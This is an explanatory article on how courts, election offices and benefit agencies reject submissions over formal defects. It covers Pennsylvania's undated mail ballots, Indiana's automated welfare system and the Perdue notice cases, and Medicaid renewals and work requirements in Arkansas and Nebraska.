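# Automated Rejection of Applications and Court Filings over Formal Defects

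## What a rejection on form is, and why formal rules exist

Courts, benefit agencies and election offices check most submissions before anyone considers what the person is asking for. Staff or software check whether the form is complete, whether it arrived on time, and whether the file format is correct and the name matches other records. An intake screen is any check that a submission must pass before its merits are considered. A formal defect is a fault in how someone made the submission, such as a missing page or a wrong code. A formal rejection is a refusal on that ground alone, without a decision on the claim. Benefit agencies call this a procedural denial.

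In November 2022, for example, election officials in Pennsylvania rejected a mail ballot from Bette Eakin, an Erie County resident, because she had not written a date on the outer return envelope. Eakin is blind and, as Courthouse News reported, physically unable to vote in person. Eakin, Democratic Party committees and a teachers' union sued the election boards of all 67 Pennsylvania counties. In August 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, ruled that discarding ballots over a missing or wrong date violates the Constitution. Judge D. Brooks Smith's opinion is in the *Appendix* (2026) to a petition asking the Supreme Court to review the case.

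Software played a small and harmless part in this. When a mail ballot arrives, county staff stamp the envelope with the time and scan a barcode unique to the voter, which records the time of receipt in SURE, the statewide voter register. The county then knows whose ballot it has and whether it arrived before the deadline of 8 p.m. on Election Day. The handwritten date is not needed to establish either fact, and people, not software, inspected it and set the envelope aside. State law at the time gave voters no right to be told of the defect or to cure (correct) it. Some counties told voters anyway, so a few could vote again, while others never learned that their vote had not counted. Pennsylvania has since acquired a notice-and-cure mandate, according to Casemine's *Third Circuit Declines En Banc Review*, a commentary on the case.

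### Form, substance and the four outcomes

The substantive question about a vote is whether the voter is qualified. Pennsylvania requires a voter to be at least 18, to have been a US citizen for at least a month and a resident of the district for at least 30 days, and not to be in prison for a felony. County boards check these requirements when a person applies for a mail ballot, by comparing the application with the register. The date on the ballot envelope is not evidence about any of them.

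Other requirements are harder to sort. Leaving a pay slip out of a food aid application is a formal mistake, since it doesn't change the applicant's income, but without the slip an official cannot tell what that income is. Lawyers disagree about the line too. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids officials to deny anyone the vote over a paperwork error that is "not material" to whether the person is qualified, which seems to describe Eakin's case. But in 2024 the Third Circuit read that provision as covering only rules on who may vote, not rules on how a qualified voter casts a ballot, so Eakin had to win on constitutional grounds.

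An intake screen can admit or reject, and the claim behind the submission can be good or bad, which gives four outcomes.

| | The screen admits it | The screen rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good claim** | The claim goes forward and should succeed | False rejection: an eligible person loses over form |
| **Bad claim** | The claim goes forward, and a later reviewer may still refuse it | The claim fails, though nobody examined it |

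Strict screening is easier to defend when a wrongly accepted submission cannot be rejected later. A court that accepts a hopeless lawsuit loses only some of a judge's time, because the judge can still dismiss it. Election staff cannot withdraw an invalid ballot once they have separated it from its envelope, because they can no longer tell which ballot it was.

It also matters whether the defect is more common among bad claims than good ones. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 submissions are good. If 2% of people forget the date regardless of the quality of their claim, the screen rejects 20 submissions, 19 of them falsely. If instead 40% of the bad claims and 2% of the good ones have the defect, the screen rejects 20 bad claims and the same 19 good ones. Pennsylvania's date rule looks like the first case. The chief clerk of Lancaster County's election board, one of only two boards that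 defended the rule in the trial court, testified that a missing date was no reason to suspect fraud.

False rejections are also hard to count. An agency knows how many submissions it turned away, but not how many were good, because nobody decided those claims. Ballots are an unusually clear case because the county has already checked eligibility. According to Smith, counties discarded more than 10,000 ballots over the date in the 2022 general election. In 2024, after the state redesigned the envelope, the figure was roughly 4,500, or 0.064% of all votes. The two elections differed in other ways, but such a large drop suggests that a form's layout considerably affects how many people get it wrong. The Record Online's *Federal appeals court says misdated ballots still valid* reported that dates accounted for 23% of rejected mail ballots in 2024, while 33% came in late and 17% had no signature.

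### The case for formal rules

Formal rules still serve a purpose. The US Supreme Court has said that elections need substantial regulation to have "some sort of order, rather than chaos", and the same holds for courts and welfare offices. An 8 p.m. deadline is the same for everyone, and an official can apply it without knowing or liking the voter. It is also quick to apply, which matters when almost two million people vote by mail, as they did in Pennsylvania in 2024. A stamp and a scan leave a record that an auditor or a losing candidate can check months later. In a lawsuit, formal rules also protect the defendant, who cannot prepare an answer to a complaint that never arrived or that does not state the claim.

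Election officials and parties most often cite fraud as the reason for formal requirements. Some requirements plainly help prevent it, and Smith accepted an obvious connection between showing identification at a polling place and catching impostors. The Republican National Committee, which defended the date rule, said that dating the envelope also helped prevent fraud and made voting more solemn, as signing and dating a will does. Smith answered that the signature already supplies whatever solemnity there is. The Republicans had one example of fraud, the only known case in six years of elections in which the date had been of any use. A woman in Lancaster County had filled in and mailed her recently dead mother's ballot, with a date later than the death. The county had already caught this without relying on the date, because it had taken the mother off the rolls and the barcode scan flagged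 the ballot as invalid.

Six Third Circuit judges dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case in October 2025 (*Eakin v. Adams County Board of Elections*, 2025). The Supreme Court then asked the Trump administration for its view, according to *Supreme Court asks Trump administration views on Pennsylvania mail-in ballot dispute* (Chung, 2026). The Department of Justice replied in December 2026 with its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, which calls the ruling incorrect and urges the Court to take the case. The department mainly argues that judges should not weigh burdens against benefits at all when a rule on the time, place or manner of voting treats everyone alike. It also argues that refusing to count a ballot over a minor technical error does not necessarily violate the right to vote, according to *Trump DOJ asks Supreme Court to make voting restrictions harder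 to challenge* (Rivas, 2026). Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, an outlet whose founder, Marc Elias, heads the law firm that represents Eakin.

The administration's position has some merit, even if the date rule seems silly. A formal rule is useful partly because everyone knows in advance what it requires, and officials lose some of that certainty if a court may weigh the rule again after each election.

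### Why fixed rules catch the wrong cases

The date rule once had a purpose. Pennsylvania let some soldiers vote by mail from 1937, and their ballots counted if they had completed them by Election Day, however late the envelopes arrived. Counties needed a way to tell when a soldier had voted. For a few years they used the postmark, and in 1945 legislators required a date on the envelope. In 1968 legislators changed the deadline so that counties had to receive ballots by Election Day, which left the date with no purpose. They removed the instruction to set aside ballots dated too late, but kept the one telling voters to "fill out, date and sign" the declaration. For the next half century, counties counted absentee ballots with missing or wrong dates. Then in 2019 the state opened mail voting to everybody, and in the litigation that followed, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that this wording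 required counties to reject such ballots.

Few rules lose their purpose so completely, but the underlying problem is general. Whoever writes a rule picks a feature that is easy to observe and that usually goes along with what matters. When one occurs without the other, the rule is overinclusive (it covers cases outside its purpose) or underinclusive (it misses cases within it). The date rule was both, since it excluded Eakin and would have let through any fraudster who wrote a plausible date.

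Legal theorists contrast rules with standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts, such as a limit of 30 days, while a standard, such as "within a reasonable time", leaves the judgment for the particular case. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) described the difference as one of timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to apply. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treated the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from this timing, so a rule need not be crude. Pennsylvania could have kept a fixed rule on dates with an exception for any ballot that the county had stamped on time. Each exception makes the rule fit better, but also makes it longer and harder for ordinary people to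 follow.

### Administrative burden, and the argument that hurdles are useful

A voter can easily include a date, but many formal requirements are harder to meet, and researchers on public administration study the burdens they place on people. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, define administrative burden as people's experience of a policy's implementation as onerous, and divide it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a program exists, whether one qualifies, and how to apply and stay enrolled. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent on forms, documents and replies to official letters. Psychological costs are the emotional effects of dealing with the state, such as stress or shame.

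These burdens can keep some people from applying at all, and those people don't appear in the agency's figures. Others apply but make a mistake with a document or miss a deadline, and the agency records a formal rejection. Even an easy requirement can do a lot of harm if the penalty for missing it is large. In the Eakin case, the Republican side argued that the court should consider only the burden of complying, which for a date is a few seconds' work. Smith disagreed, and gave the example of a law that kept candidates off the ballot for two years because of a typing error in their petition. The burden of such a law would not be light, even though typing errors are easy to avoid.

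Economists have argued, on the other side, that a restriction can benefit the people it is imposed on. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, consider a government that wants to give money to people who can earn little, but can observe only what they do earn. If the payment is generous, a more able person may work less to qualify. A restriction that hurts this impostor more than the intended recipient lets the government pay the recipient more. In their numerical example, the more able person earns 2 an hour and the less able person earns 1. With no limit on what the less able person may earn, the largest payment that does not tempt the other to pose as poor is 1.25. If the government pays only people who earn no more than 3.6, which is less than the recipient would choose to earn, it can raise the payment to 1.575. Even with the restriction,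 the recipient's utility (the economists' measure of well-being) rises from 3.454 to 3.500. The more able person's utility falls from 3.783 to 3.748, so total utility increases.

Nichols and Zeckhauser extend the argument to pure nuisances, which they call ordeals. Suppose that one eligible person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. A tedious procedure that reduces an applicant's well-being by 11 units will deter the second person but not the first. They suggest that the "tedious administrative procedures" of many welfare programs may sort applicants in this way.

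For that to work, the hurdle has to be a greater burden for people with little need than for people with great need. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their two-person examples probably overstate the gains, and that any workable set of restrictions will deny benefits to some of the intended recipients. Economists have since tested who gives up in real programs. Most formal rejections also don't fit the theory, which assumes that a person sees the ordeal, compares it with the benefit and decides whether to go through with it. Eakin had already taken the trouble to obtain and return a mail ballot when it was rejected for the omission. An agency can learn very little from an accidental mistake about how much the person wanted or needed what they applied for.

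### Three kinds of screening software

The simplest screening software tests each submission against fixed conditions written by a programmer, such as whether the date field is filled in, the file is a PDF, and the submission arrived before the deadline. Each check works the same way every time. It goes wrong when the programmer has misread the law or failed to foresee a case, such as an applicant with only one name filling in a form that requires a surname. A check can also work as intended and still produce a false rejection because the rule behind it is bad.

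In data matching, a computer checks a person's details against other records. Pennsylvania's barcode scan is an example, and it worked well in the Lancaster case. The quality of the result depends on records the applicant may never have seen. A clerk may have spelled a name differently years ago, two people may share a name and a birthday, or a database may still hold an old address. A mismatch shows only that two records disagree, and the mistake may well be in the agency's record.

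Learned models are programs that developers train on many examples instead of writing out each condition. They can read documents that fixed checks cannot handle, such as a handwritten date, a scanned pay slip or the text of a legal brief, but they can also misread them. A model may take a 1 for a 7, overlook a signature in an unusual place, or report that a page is missing when it is there. Mistakes are more likely on documents unlike the training examples, such as those in a less common language or shaky handwriting, and it is often hard to say why a particular mistake occurred. Agencies also combine the three. If a model misreads a date of birth on a scan and the software then compares that date with a register, the applicant receives notice of a mismatch and cannot know that the misreading caused it.

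### When the clerk can no longer overlook a defect

People commonly live with an overinclusive rule by not enforcing it. Some counties counted undated ballots for fifty years while the date requirement stayed in the statute. Similarly, a court clerk may accept a filing with the wrong cover sheet, or a caseworker may phone about a missing page. This unwritten leniency corrects some of the mistakes such rules produce.

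A fixed check has no such leniency unless somebody programs it in. When an agency replaces the clerk with a check, the written rule applies in full, possibly for the first time, and formal rejections can rise even though the law has not changed. Automation also turns standards into rules. Software cannot apply "a reasonable time" until someone decides how many days that is, and that person may be a contractor or a programmer with no authority over the law. A wrongly coded condition also affects every applicant until someone notices, whereas a careless clerk affects the people at one counter.

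However, clerks are not always lenient, and their leniency can be unfair. In Pennsylvania, whether voters heard about a missing date depended on their county. A clerk with discretion can also use it to help only people who seem respectable. An automated check at least treats the same defect the same way. Strictness doesn't require automation, though. In Pennsylvania, it came from judges interpreting a statute, and staff carried it out by hand.

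The effect of an automated check depends largely on when it runs and what the agency does with the result. If an online form cannot be submitted without a date, the applicant adds it in a few seconds and no rejection follows. If the same check runs after the deadline and the agency closes the file automatically, the applicant loses the whole claim over the same omission. An agency can also have the software send every defect to a staff member authorized to excuse it, which keeps some of the old leniency if staff have time to look.

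## Indiana's automated welfare offices, 2007 to 2009

Until 2007, applicants for public benefits in Indiana dealt with a caseworker at a county office, who interviewed them, had their paper file at hand, answered questions and sorted out problems. The state then replaced most of this with call centers, online forms and central document processing. The change affected the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF, cash aid for poor families with children) and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes).

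Governor Mitch Daniels announced the plan in 2006 and called the existing system wasteful and prone to fraud. Officials expected the new one to cost less and be more convenient. They also worried that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud, as when a caseworker and members of an Indianapolis church defrauded the state of $62,000. But *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that Indiana's SNAP error rates in 2007 were only slightly above the national average and below those of Ohio and Michigan.

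In December 2006 Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. In March 2007 about 70% of the staff at the state's welfare agency, the Family and Social Services Administration, became employees of IBM's partner Affiliated Computer Services. The state still made the final decision on who was eligible. Twelve counties switched to the new system in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The system then covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and 48% of the state's caseload.

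### How a renewal became a "failure to cooperate"

Sheila Perdue, of Madison County, had received food stamps and Medicaid for three or four years when she had to renew both in December 2007. Renewal, or recertification, involved much the same steps as a first application. Perdue had nerve damage in both ears and several other illnesses, and had trouble hearing, reading and understanding what people told her. In *Perdue v. Murphy* (2010), the Court of Appeals of Indiana recounted what happened, as she alleged it in her lawsuit.

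The agency's computer system scheduled phone interviews, and clients in the automated counties received a notice of when to expect the call. Those who missed it and did not reschedule in time lost their claims. Perdue took the call but had difficulty hearing the interviewer. She asked to meet in person, but the agency refused.

After the interview, clients received Form 2032, a checklist showing which kinds of proof they had to send, such as proof of residence or utility costs. Perdue asked for help with the documents at the agency's help center in Anderson. The staff refused, so she sent what she could.

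At the processing center in Marion, an employee scanned each document and attached it to an electronic case file by barcode, case number or Social Security number. By one estimate in the court record, 1.2% of documents never got attached to any file, and a single missing document could be enough for a denial. If an applicant sent ten documents and each independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one going missing would be about one in nine. The backlog was a bigger problem. Wu and Meyer, citing Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, put the number of unprocessed or lost documents at about 11,000 in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 by early 2009. Advocates called the center "the black hole in Marion", according to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*.

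Software then placed each case in a queue as a series of tasks, and any available worker took the next one, so nobody was responsible for a whole case. When a worker concluded that something was missing, the agency recorded a three-digit reason code, and the client received a letter with the matching stock phrase. Perdue received her letter in January 2008. It said the agency was ending her food stamps because she had not returned a signed form and because she had new or increased unearned income. It also said her Medicaid would stop because of "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility" and "failure to cooperate in verifying income". She didn't know what she had failed to do and did not appeal.

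Indiana's system combined rule-based automation with outsourcing and did not use machine learning. Software scheduled the interviews, stored the scans and distributed the work, while people conducted the interviews, indexed the documents and judged whether the proof was sufficient. These workers were under pressure to look fast. According to Eubanks, call center workers who had fallen far behind sometimes recommended denials prematurely to improve their timeliness figures, then advised the applicant to reapply or appeal.

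Calling a formal defect a "failure to cooperate" put the blame on the client. A page could be missing because the client had ignored a request, but also because a fax had failed or a worker had indexed the page to the wrong case. Staff often assumed that the client was at fault. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in the hospital with terminal cancer. She lost her benefits even though she phoned the call center to explain.

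### Why the state ended the contract

The call centers left tens of thousands of calls unanswered, and clients who did get through spoke to a different person each time. Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, before it reached Indianapolis, and asked IBM that March for a plan to fix the problems. The state ended the contract in late 2009 after complaints about long waits, lost documents and improper rejections, according to WFYI (2018), an Indianapolis public broadcaster. Daniels called the plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". IBM blamed unforeseen economic, political and natural events, and there had been a recession and severe floods. But the state had also had some warning, because Texas had canceled a similar project in 2007 after its contractor, Accenture, wrongly ended thousands of children's coverage.

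Indiana and IBM sued each other. Judge David Dreyer ruled for IBM in 2012 and blamed both sides, but the Indiana Supreme Court later found in *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (2016) that IBM had materially breached the contract. The state adopted a hybrid system that kept parts of IBM's and restored face-to-face help, instead of returning to paper. Dreyer considered the hybrid better than what Indiana had before 2007, according to IBJ's *Indiana can't collect on IBM welfare lawsuit, judge rules*. Online forms and scanning alone were therefore probably not enough to cause the failure, as the state had also removed the people who used to catch mistakes.

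### Measuring the losses

The Nation reported that the state issued 54% more denials than in the previous three years, and that more than a million people had lost benefits or failed to get them by 2009. Those figures are hard to interpret because a recession brings in more applications, including more from people who don't qualify. Wu and Meyer could make a better comparison because the rollout stopped partway. They compared the 59 automated counties with a control group of most of the others, leaving out Marion and Lake counties, which are much larger than the rest.

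The automated counties were poorer and more rural, so their enrollment differed from the start. The method, called difference-in-differences, requires only that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the new system. For SNAP, they had done so for 18 years before it. In simplified form, Wu and Meyer estimated this equation:

log(recipients) = county effect + month effect + δ × automated + population controls + error

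"Automated" is 1 for a county in the months after it switched and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the month effect accounts for statewide changes such as the recession. δ is approximately the percentage change caused by automation. A second version estimates the change separately for each quarter before and after the switch.

The data were state records on nearly 3 million recipients, linked to federal tax records. They showed when each person joined and left a program, and their earnings before the rollout.

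| | SNAP | TANF | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrollment after one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Average over three years | −10% | −19% | −3% |
| Four years after the system ended | −3%, not statistically significant | No difference | −2% |
| Increase in share leaving each month, in percentage points | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.04, not statistically significant |
| Usual time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
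| Recipients still enrolled after a year | 52% | 30% | 76% |

These declines are relative to the other counties. SNAP enrollment was rising elsewhere in Indiana as the recession deepened, so a county's enrollment could decline in relative terms without shrinking much. The SNAP results hardly changed when Wu and Meyer added border counties in neighboring states to the control group. Enrollment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed almost no effect, as one would expect if the new system caused the declines.

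The evidence of a decline is weaker for Medicaid than for SNAP and TANF. The 59 counties switched in batches, and neighboring counties may have had other things in common, so their results can't be treated as independent. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the three-year declines in SNAP and TANF remained statistically significant at the 10% level, but the Medicaid decline did not.

The estimates also include people lost for any reason, whether the agency turned them down over a document, they gave up while on hold or they never applied. Since some of these people were not eligible and others were never rejected, the 15% is not a count of false rejections.

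### Why the programs differed

The number of people joining each program fell by similar amounts relative to the population, and the programs differed mainly in how many people left. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income in between, so they had many more chances to lose a document or miss a call. Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year, and hospitals and other providers had a financial reason to help them.

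The renewal procedures must account for most of the gap between the programs, since people enrolled in all three fared so differently in each. TANF recipients tend to be worse off and might have coped less well with the new procedures, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who were receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over the next three years, automation reduced this group's TANF enrollment by 11.5%, its SNAP enrollment by 4.2% and its Medicaid enrollment by 0.02%. The figures for all existing recipients were similar, at 10.1%, 4.5% and 0.5%.

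It is less clear why the Medicaid decline outlasted the system. Wu and Meyer attribute TANF's full recovery to turnover, because Indiana limits adults to 24 months of TANF and few of those enrolled in 2007 would still have been enrolled years later. They leave the cause of the lasting Medicaid decline to future research. Slow turnover may explain part of the decline's persistence. If 76% of Medicaid recipients stayed on each year, a third of any group would still be enrolled after four years, compared with 7% for SNAP and under 1% for TANF. A person who failed to get onto Medicaid in 2008 and did not try again could therefore keep enrollment lower for a long time.

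### Who was lost at application and at renewal

Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory of ordeals predicts that a tedious procedure will mostly deter people who need the benefit least. Wu and Meyer tested this by comparing the people who joined and left SNAP in the two groups of counties. Their measures of need included past income, education, disability and benefit size.

After automation, people who joined SNAP in the affected counties had 8.9% lower average incomes over the years 2005 to 2007 than would otherwise have been expected, and a 6.7% higher rate of disability. Automation had therefore screened out better-off applicants, as the theory predicts. But people who left SNAP were also poorer than expected, with 7.9% lower incomes and a 5.1% higher rate of disability, so the system was removing needier people at renewal.

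This does not show up in an average over all recipients. Those on SNAP after automation had past incomes 2.8% lower than expected, so the program appeared slightly better targeted. To see how that can happen, suppose a hypothetical program has 1,000 recipients, half in greater need and half in lesser need. In a normal year, 100 people from each half leave and 100 similar people replace them. In the first year of a new system, the numbers are as follows.

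| | At the start | Leave | Join | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater need | 500 | 150 | 90 | 440 |
| Lesser need | 500 | 110 | 20 | 410 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 110 | 850 |

Needier people now make up 52% of recipients instead of 50%. But 50 more of them than usual have lost their benefits at renewal, compared with 10 more of the less needy. The needier group's share has risen only because so few less needy people joined the program.

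Wu and Meyer suggest that burdens drive away both people who can manage without the benefit and people who are least able to deal with the paperwork. The first group is mostly new applicants, and the second is mostly people who have depended on a program for some time. This explanation fits the results, although enrollment records cannot show why a particular person dropped out. The pattern is clear for SNAP, where nearly all the measures agree. For TANF and Medicaid, most estimates point the same way, but many are too imprecise to rely on.

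Many of the "less needy" people who stayed away were still poor, since a household normally qualified for SNAP only if its gross income was below 130% of the federal poverty line. Some were probably ineligible, since the share of Indiana's SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008 compared with the country as a whole. This is some evidence that the stricter system achieved one of its aims. Even so, Wu and Meyer doubt that the benefit justified the harm, because the added wrongful losses fell mainly on needier people.

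### *Perdue v. Gargano* and the duty to name the defect

In March 2008 the American Civil Liberties Union of Indiana filed a class action, with Perdue as one of the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs mainly argued that a letter whose only explanation was "failure to cooperate" violated the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states from taking away a person's benefits without due process. They said the agency had to name any document it believed was missing.

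The state replied that the letter was only the last step in a longer process. It argued that clients knew what the agency required because they had already been interviewed, received Form 2032 and been given a phone number for questions. It also said that due process does not require all the information to come in a single letter, and that clients can appeal because no agency is infallible. Dreyer, who was also the trial judge in this case, accepted that the process as a whole gave enough notice.

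The Court of Appeals disagreed in 2010. A client might have sent a document that the agency then lost, or sent one that proved the same thing as the one requested. The agency might not have asked for the document properly, or might have had no right to ask for it. A client who did not know which document was in dispute would have to be ready to prove on appeal that the agency had received every one. Because the agency now kept few paper records, the client had to keep the copies and proof of delivery. The state's lawyer had no answer when the judges asked why the caseworker could not name the missing item.

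In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about the denial letters. Justice Brent Dickson wrote for a unanimous court that giving people information from which they might deduce the reason for a denial is "no process at all". A notice has to state the precise reason so that the applicant can check whether the agency is right. This is a modest demand, since a worker who has found a document missing already knows which one it is. An applicant who knows that the agency lacks one pay slip can also send it or show that it has already arrived.

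The plaintiffs also argued that the state could not deny food stamps over a mere failure to cooperate, such as a missed call, because federal law bars only a household that "refuses to cooperate". Both lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court held that the state may deny food stamps to applicants who fail to cooperate. Indiana could therefore keep rejecting applications over formal defects, but had to explain the rejections properly. On Perdue's own claim, the court held that disability law gave her a right to reasonable help with applying, though not necessarily to a caseworker.

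Courts elsewhere are still deciding how specific a notice must be. In early 2026 a federal judge ordered Florida to send people it had removed from Medicaid since 2023 new notices detailing the household size and income it had relied on, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Florida failed to give due process to thousands kicked off Medicaid* (2026). Florida has appealed, and argues in its *Reply Brief* (2026) that due process does not require notices to show findings or calculations for each case.

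## Medicaid renewals and work requirements in the United States

Indiana required clients to complete an interview and send in documents to renew their benefits, even when nothing in their lives had changed. State Medicaid agencies now have to try to confirm eligibility from information they already hold before asking for paperwork, according to News From The States, an outlet that covers state governments. Officials call this data-matching process *ex parte* renewal.

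### How an automatic renewal works

Some weeks before a person's coverage runs out, the state's software looks the person up in other records, such as wage reports and the files of other benefit programs. It compares the income it finds with Medicaid's limit, which is about $22,000 a year for a single adult in Nebraska. If the records show that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage without the person having to do anything.

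If the records don't show whether someone is eligible, the state sends a letter or form asking for proof by a deadline, and staff review the reply. If no reply arrives in time, the agency closes the case, which counts as a procedural denial. In Missouri, people can cure the defect by sending the missing papers within 90 days of the closure, according to KRPS's *Paperwork issues meant over 16,000 Missourians lost Medicaid coverage in July* (2023), though they may need a doctor before they do so.

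The software may fail to confirm that a person is eligible because they now earn too much, but also because they are paid in cash, have just changed jobs or appear under another name in the wage file. All of these people get the same letter, though only those who earn too much have lost the right to coverage. People who move often or work irregularly are harder to match, and the letter is also less likely to reach them. The software therefore removes the paperwork for some eligible people, while others must still complete all of it.

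A state's rate of automatic renewal can change quickly. In September 2025, Nebraska automatically renewed 88% of the people who kept their Medicaid, up from an average of 69% over the previous six months (Diana and Mudumala, 2026, *A Closer Look at Nebraska*). This rise probably reflects changes in the state's data and procedures, or in who was due for renewal, more than changes in people's circumstances.

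### The renewals of 2023 and 2024

During the Covid-19 pandemic, states kept nearly all Medicaid recipients enrolled in return for extra federal money. That arrangement ended in spring 2023, and over the next year or so states rechecked everyone's eligibility. They removed about 25 million people, roughly 70% of them for procedural reasons. Galewitz, Houghton and colleagues reported in *'Worse than people can imagine'* (2023) that callers in Missouri and Florida waited on hold for more than two hours to renew.

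In Missouri's first two months, about 40,000 of the 54,000 people who lost coverage lost it for procedural reasons. Kim Evans, who ran the division that decides eligibility, could not yet say why. In Nebraska the procedural share was 50%, according to the Alliance Times-Herald's *Thousands of Nebraskans Have Lost Medicaid Coverage*. Kevin Bagley, then the state's Medicaid director, said, "The hard part is we don't know why they didn't respond." Some people had lost the form, forgotten it or not understood it. Others probably ignored it because they knew or believed they no longer qualified. Procedural denials therefore include an unknown number of people who were not eligible.

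Some people lost coverage even though they had replied. In Montana, a patient with a chronic illness returned the paperwork but still received a notice that coverage had lapsed. A clinic worker helped the patient, and after many calls, state officials said they had lost the application, the Northern Plains Independent reported. More than half of Montana's enrollees lost coverage during these renewals.

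A programming mistake caused many other people to lose coverage. Federal rules require states to check each person's eligibility separately, partly because children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. In about 30 states, the software checked the whole household together. If it could not confirm that a parent still qualified, the state sent the family a form. If nobody returned it, the state dropped the children too, even when its own data had already shown that they qualified. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) intervened, and in September 2023 it announced that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back.

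### Arkansas in 2018

An ordinary renewal mostly concerns income, which employers report to the state. A work requirement also depends on facts that existing records cover less well, such as whether a person studies, volunteers or is too sick to work. Arkansas tried a work requirement in 2018. The state used data matching to excuse many people and told the rest to report their hours every month, at first only through a website.

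More than 18,000 people lost coverage under Arkansas's Medicaid work requirement in the nine months before a federal judge ruled it unlawful, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay*. They were nearly a quarter of those subject to the requirement, and most had failed to submit the right paperwork in time. The health economist Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in the state and found that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. The share may have been lower among those who lost coverage, since people who were not working had more reason to stop reporting. Even so, failure to meet the work requirement itself can explain only a small part of the losses. If the remaining 5% had all lost coverage, they would make up only about a fifth of the people dropped.

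The policy did not achieve its main aim either. "There was no significant change in employment," said Sommers, quoted in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Medicaid work requirements begin in Nebraska*.

### How Nebraska checks for work

A 2025 federal law extends work requirements to most of the country. The requirements apply to adults aged 19 to 64 in the Medicaid expansion, which covers people on low incomes who don't qualify for Medicaid in another way. From January 2027, they must show 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity. Parents of younger children, people with serious illnesses and several other groups are exempt. Nebraska started early, on May 1, 2026, and about 70,000 people there are subject to the rule.

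Drew Gonshorowski, Nebraska's Medicaid director, described the check in an interview with Tradeoffs, a health policy podcast. The software first looks for monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so the state doesn't have to count hours. The income test also helps people with higher wages, since someone who earns $15 an hour reaches $580 in 39 hours. But 100 hours of volunteering produce no wages for the software to find. In January 2026, state officials had not yet decided how to define volunteering or whether data could identify it, and they were still exploring whether to use college enrollment records.

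To identify people exempt because of illness, the software searches medical records for diagnosis codes together with signs of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. Gonshorowski prefers this to the code lists in some other states, which would exempt anyone with a wrist splint. The stricter test makes wrongful exemptions less likely, but it can miss seriously ill people who have not been in the hospital.

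These checks rely on fixed conditions and data matching. Gonshorowski did not describe any use of AI, and it is not established that any state uses AI to read the documents people send in. In Nebraska, staff review each denial several times before sending it. The reviews can catch a misfiled pay slip, but a reviewer who finds an empty file cannot tell whether the person was working.

When the data don't settle a case, the person has to send proof or claim an exemption. Nebraska gives people who have not shown compliance 30 days' notice before it denies their application or ends their coverage, according to the Alliance Times-Herald's *Gov. Pillen, Dr. Oz Announce Nebraska is First in the Nation*.

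The test is harder for applicants than for existing members. An applicant must have worked or studied enough in the month before applying, while a member needs only one such month since the last renewal, usually a year earlier. Suppose two people worked full time until the end of February and then lost their jobs. The one already on Medicaid passes at a July renewal. The other, applying in May, fails unless exempt, because the state looks at April. People often apply for Medicaid because they have just lost a job, which also makes the test harder for them to pass.

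### Nebraska's estimate and its first results

Shortly before the first members lost coverage, Gonshorowski said that the state could confirm compliance or an exemption for about 74% of members without asking them for anything, though the share varied by month. An earlier, more cautious state estimate was that as many as 28,000 people, about 40% of those subject to the rule, might have to act, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026).

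Nebraska released the first results of its Medicaid work requirement in September 2026. NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports that Jeff Powell, a spokesperson for the state health department, called the rollout "very successful" and pointed to the shares of people who passed. Opponents emphasized the coverage losses. *MEDICAID Expansion Work Requirements*, a page by the advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, counts these losses separately for applicants and members. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) gives the reasons for them.

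| | Applicants | Existing members |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the check | May 1, 2026 | Renewals due from July 31, 2026 |
| Met the rule or were exempt (applicants); kept coverage (members) | 86% | 93% |
| Denials or losses through August | 557 | 533 |
| Share of these due to missing information | 84% | 92% |
| Approximate number checked, calculated from the rows above | 4,000 | 7,600 |

Both sides' figures can be right, because most people passed and most of those who failed did so over paperwork. About 470 applicants and 490 members failed because the state did not receive information it had requested, while about 130 people failed for other reasons.

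The state's 74% figure is harder to check, because members who passed did not necessarily pass automatically. Of the members who kept coverage, 61% were exempt, mostly as parents or for medical reasons. Another 2,449 people renewed through work or another qualifying activity, and 97% of them had reached the $580 income threshold. Joan Alker, who wrote the Georgetown analysis, takes this as a sign of how well income data can work, but notes that the state may not have used it to verify all of them.

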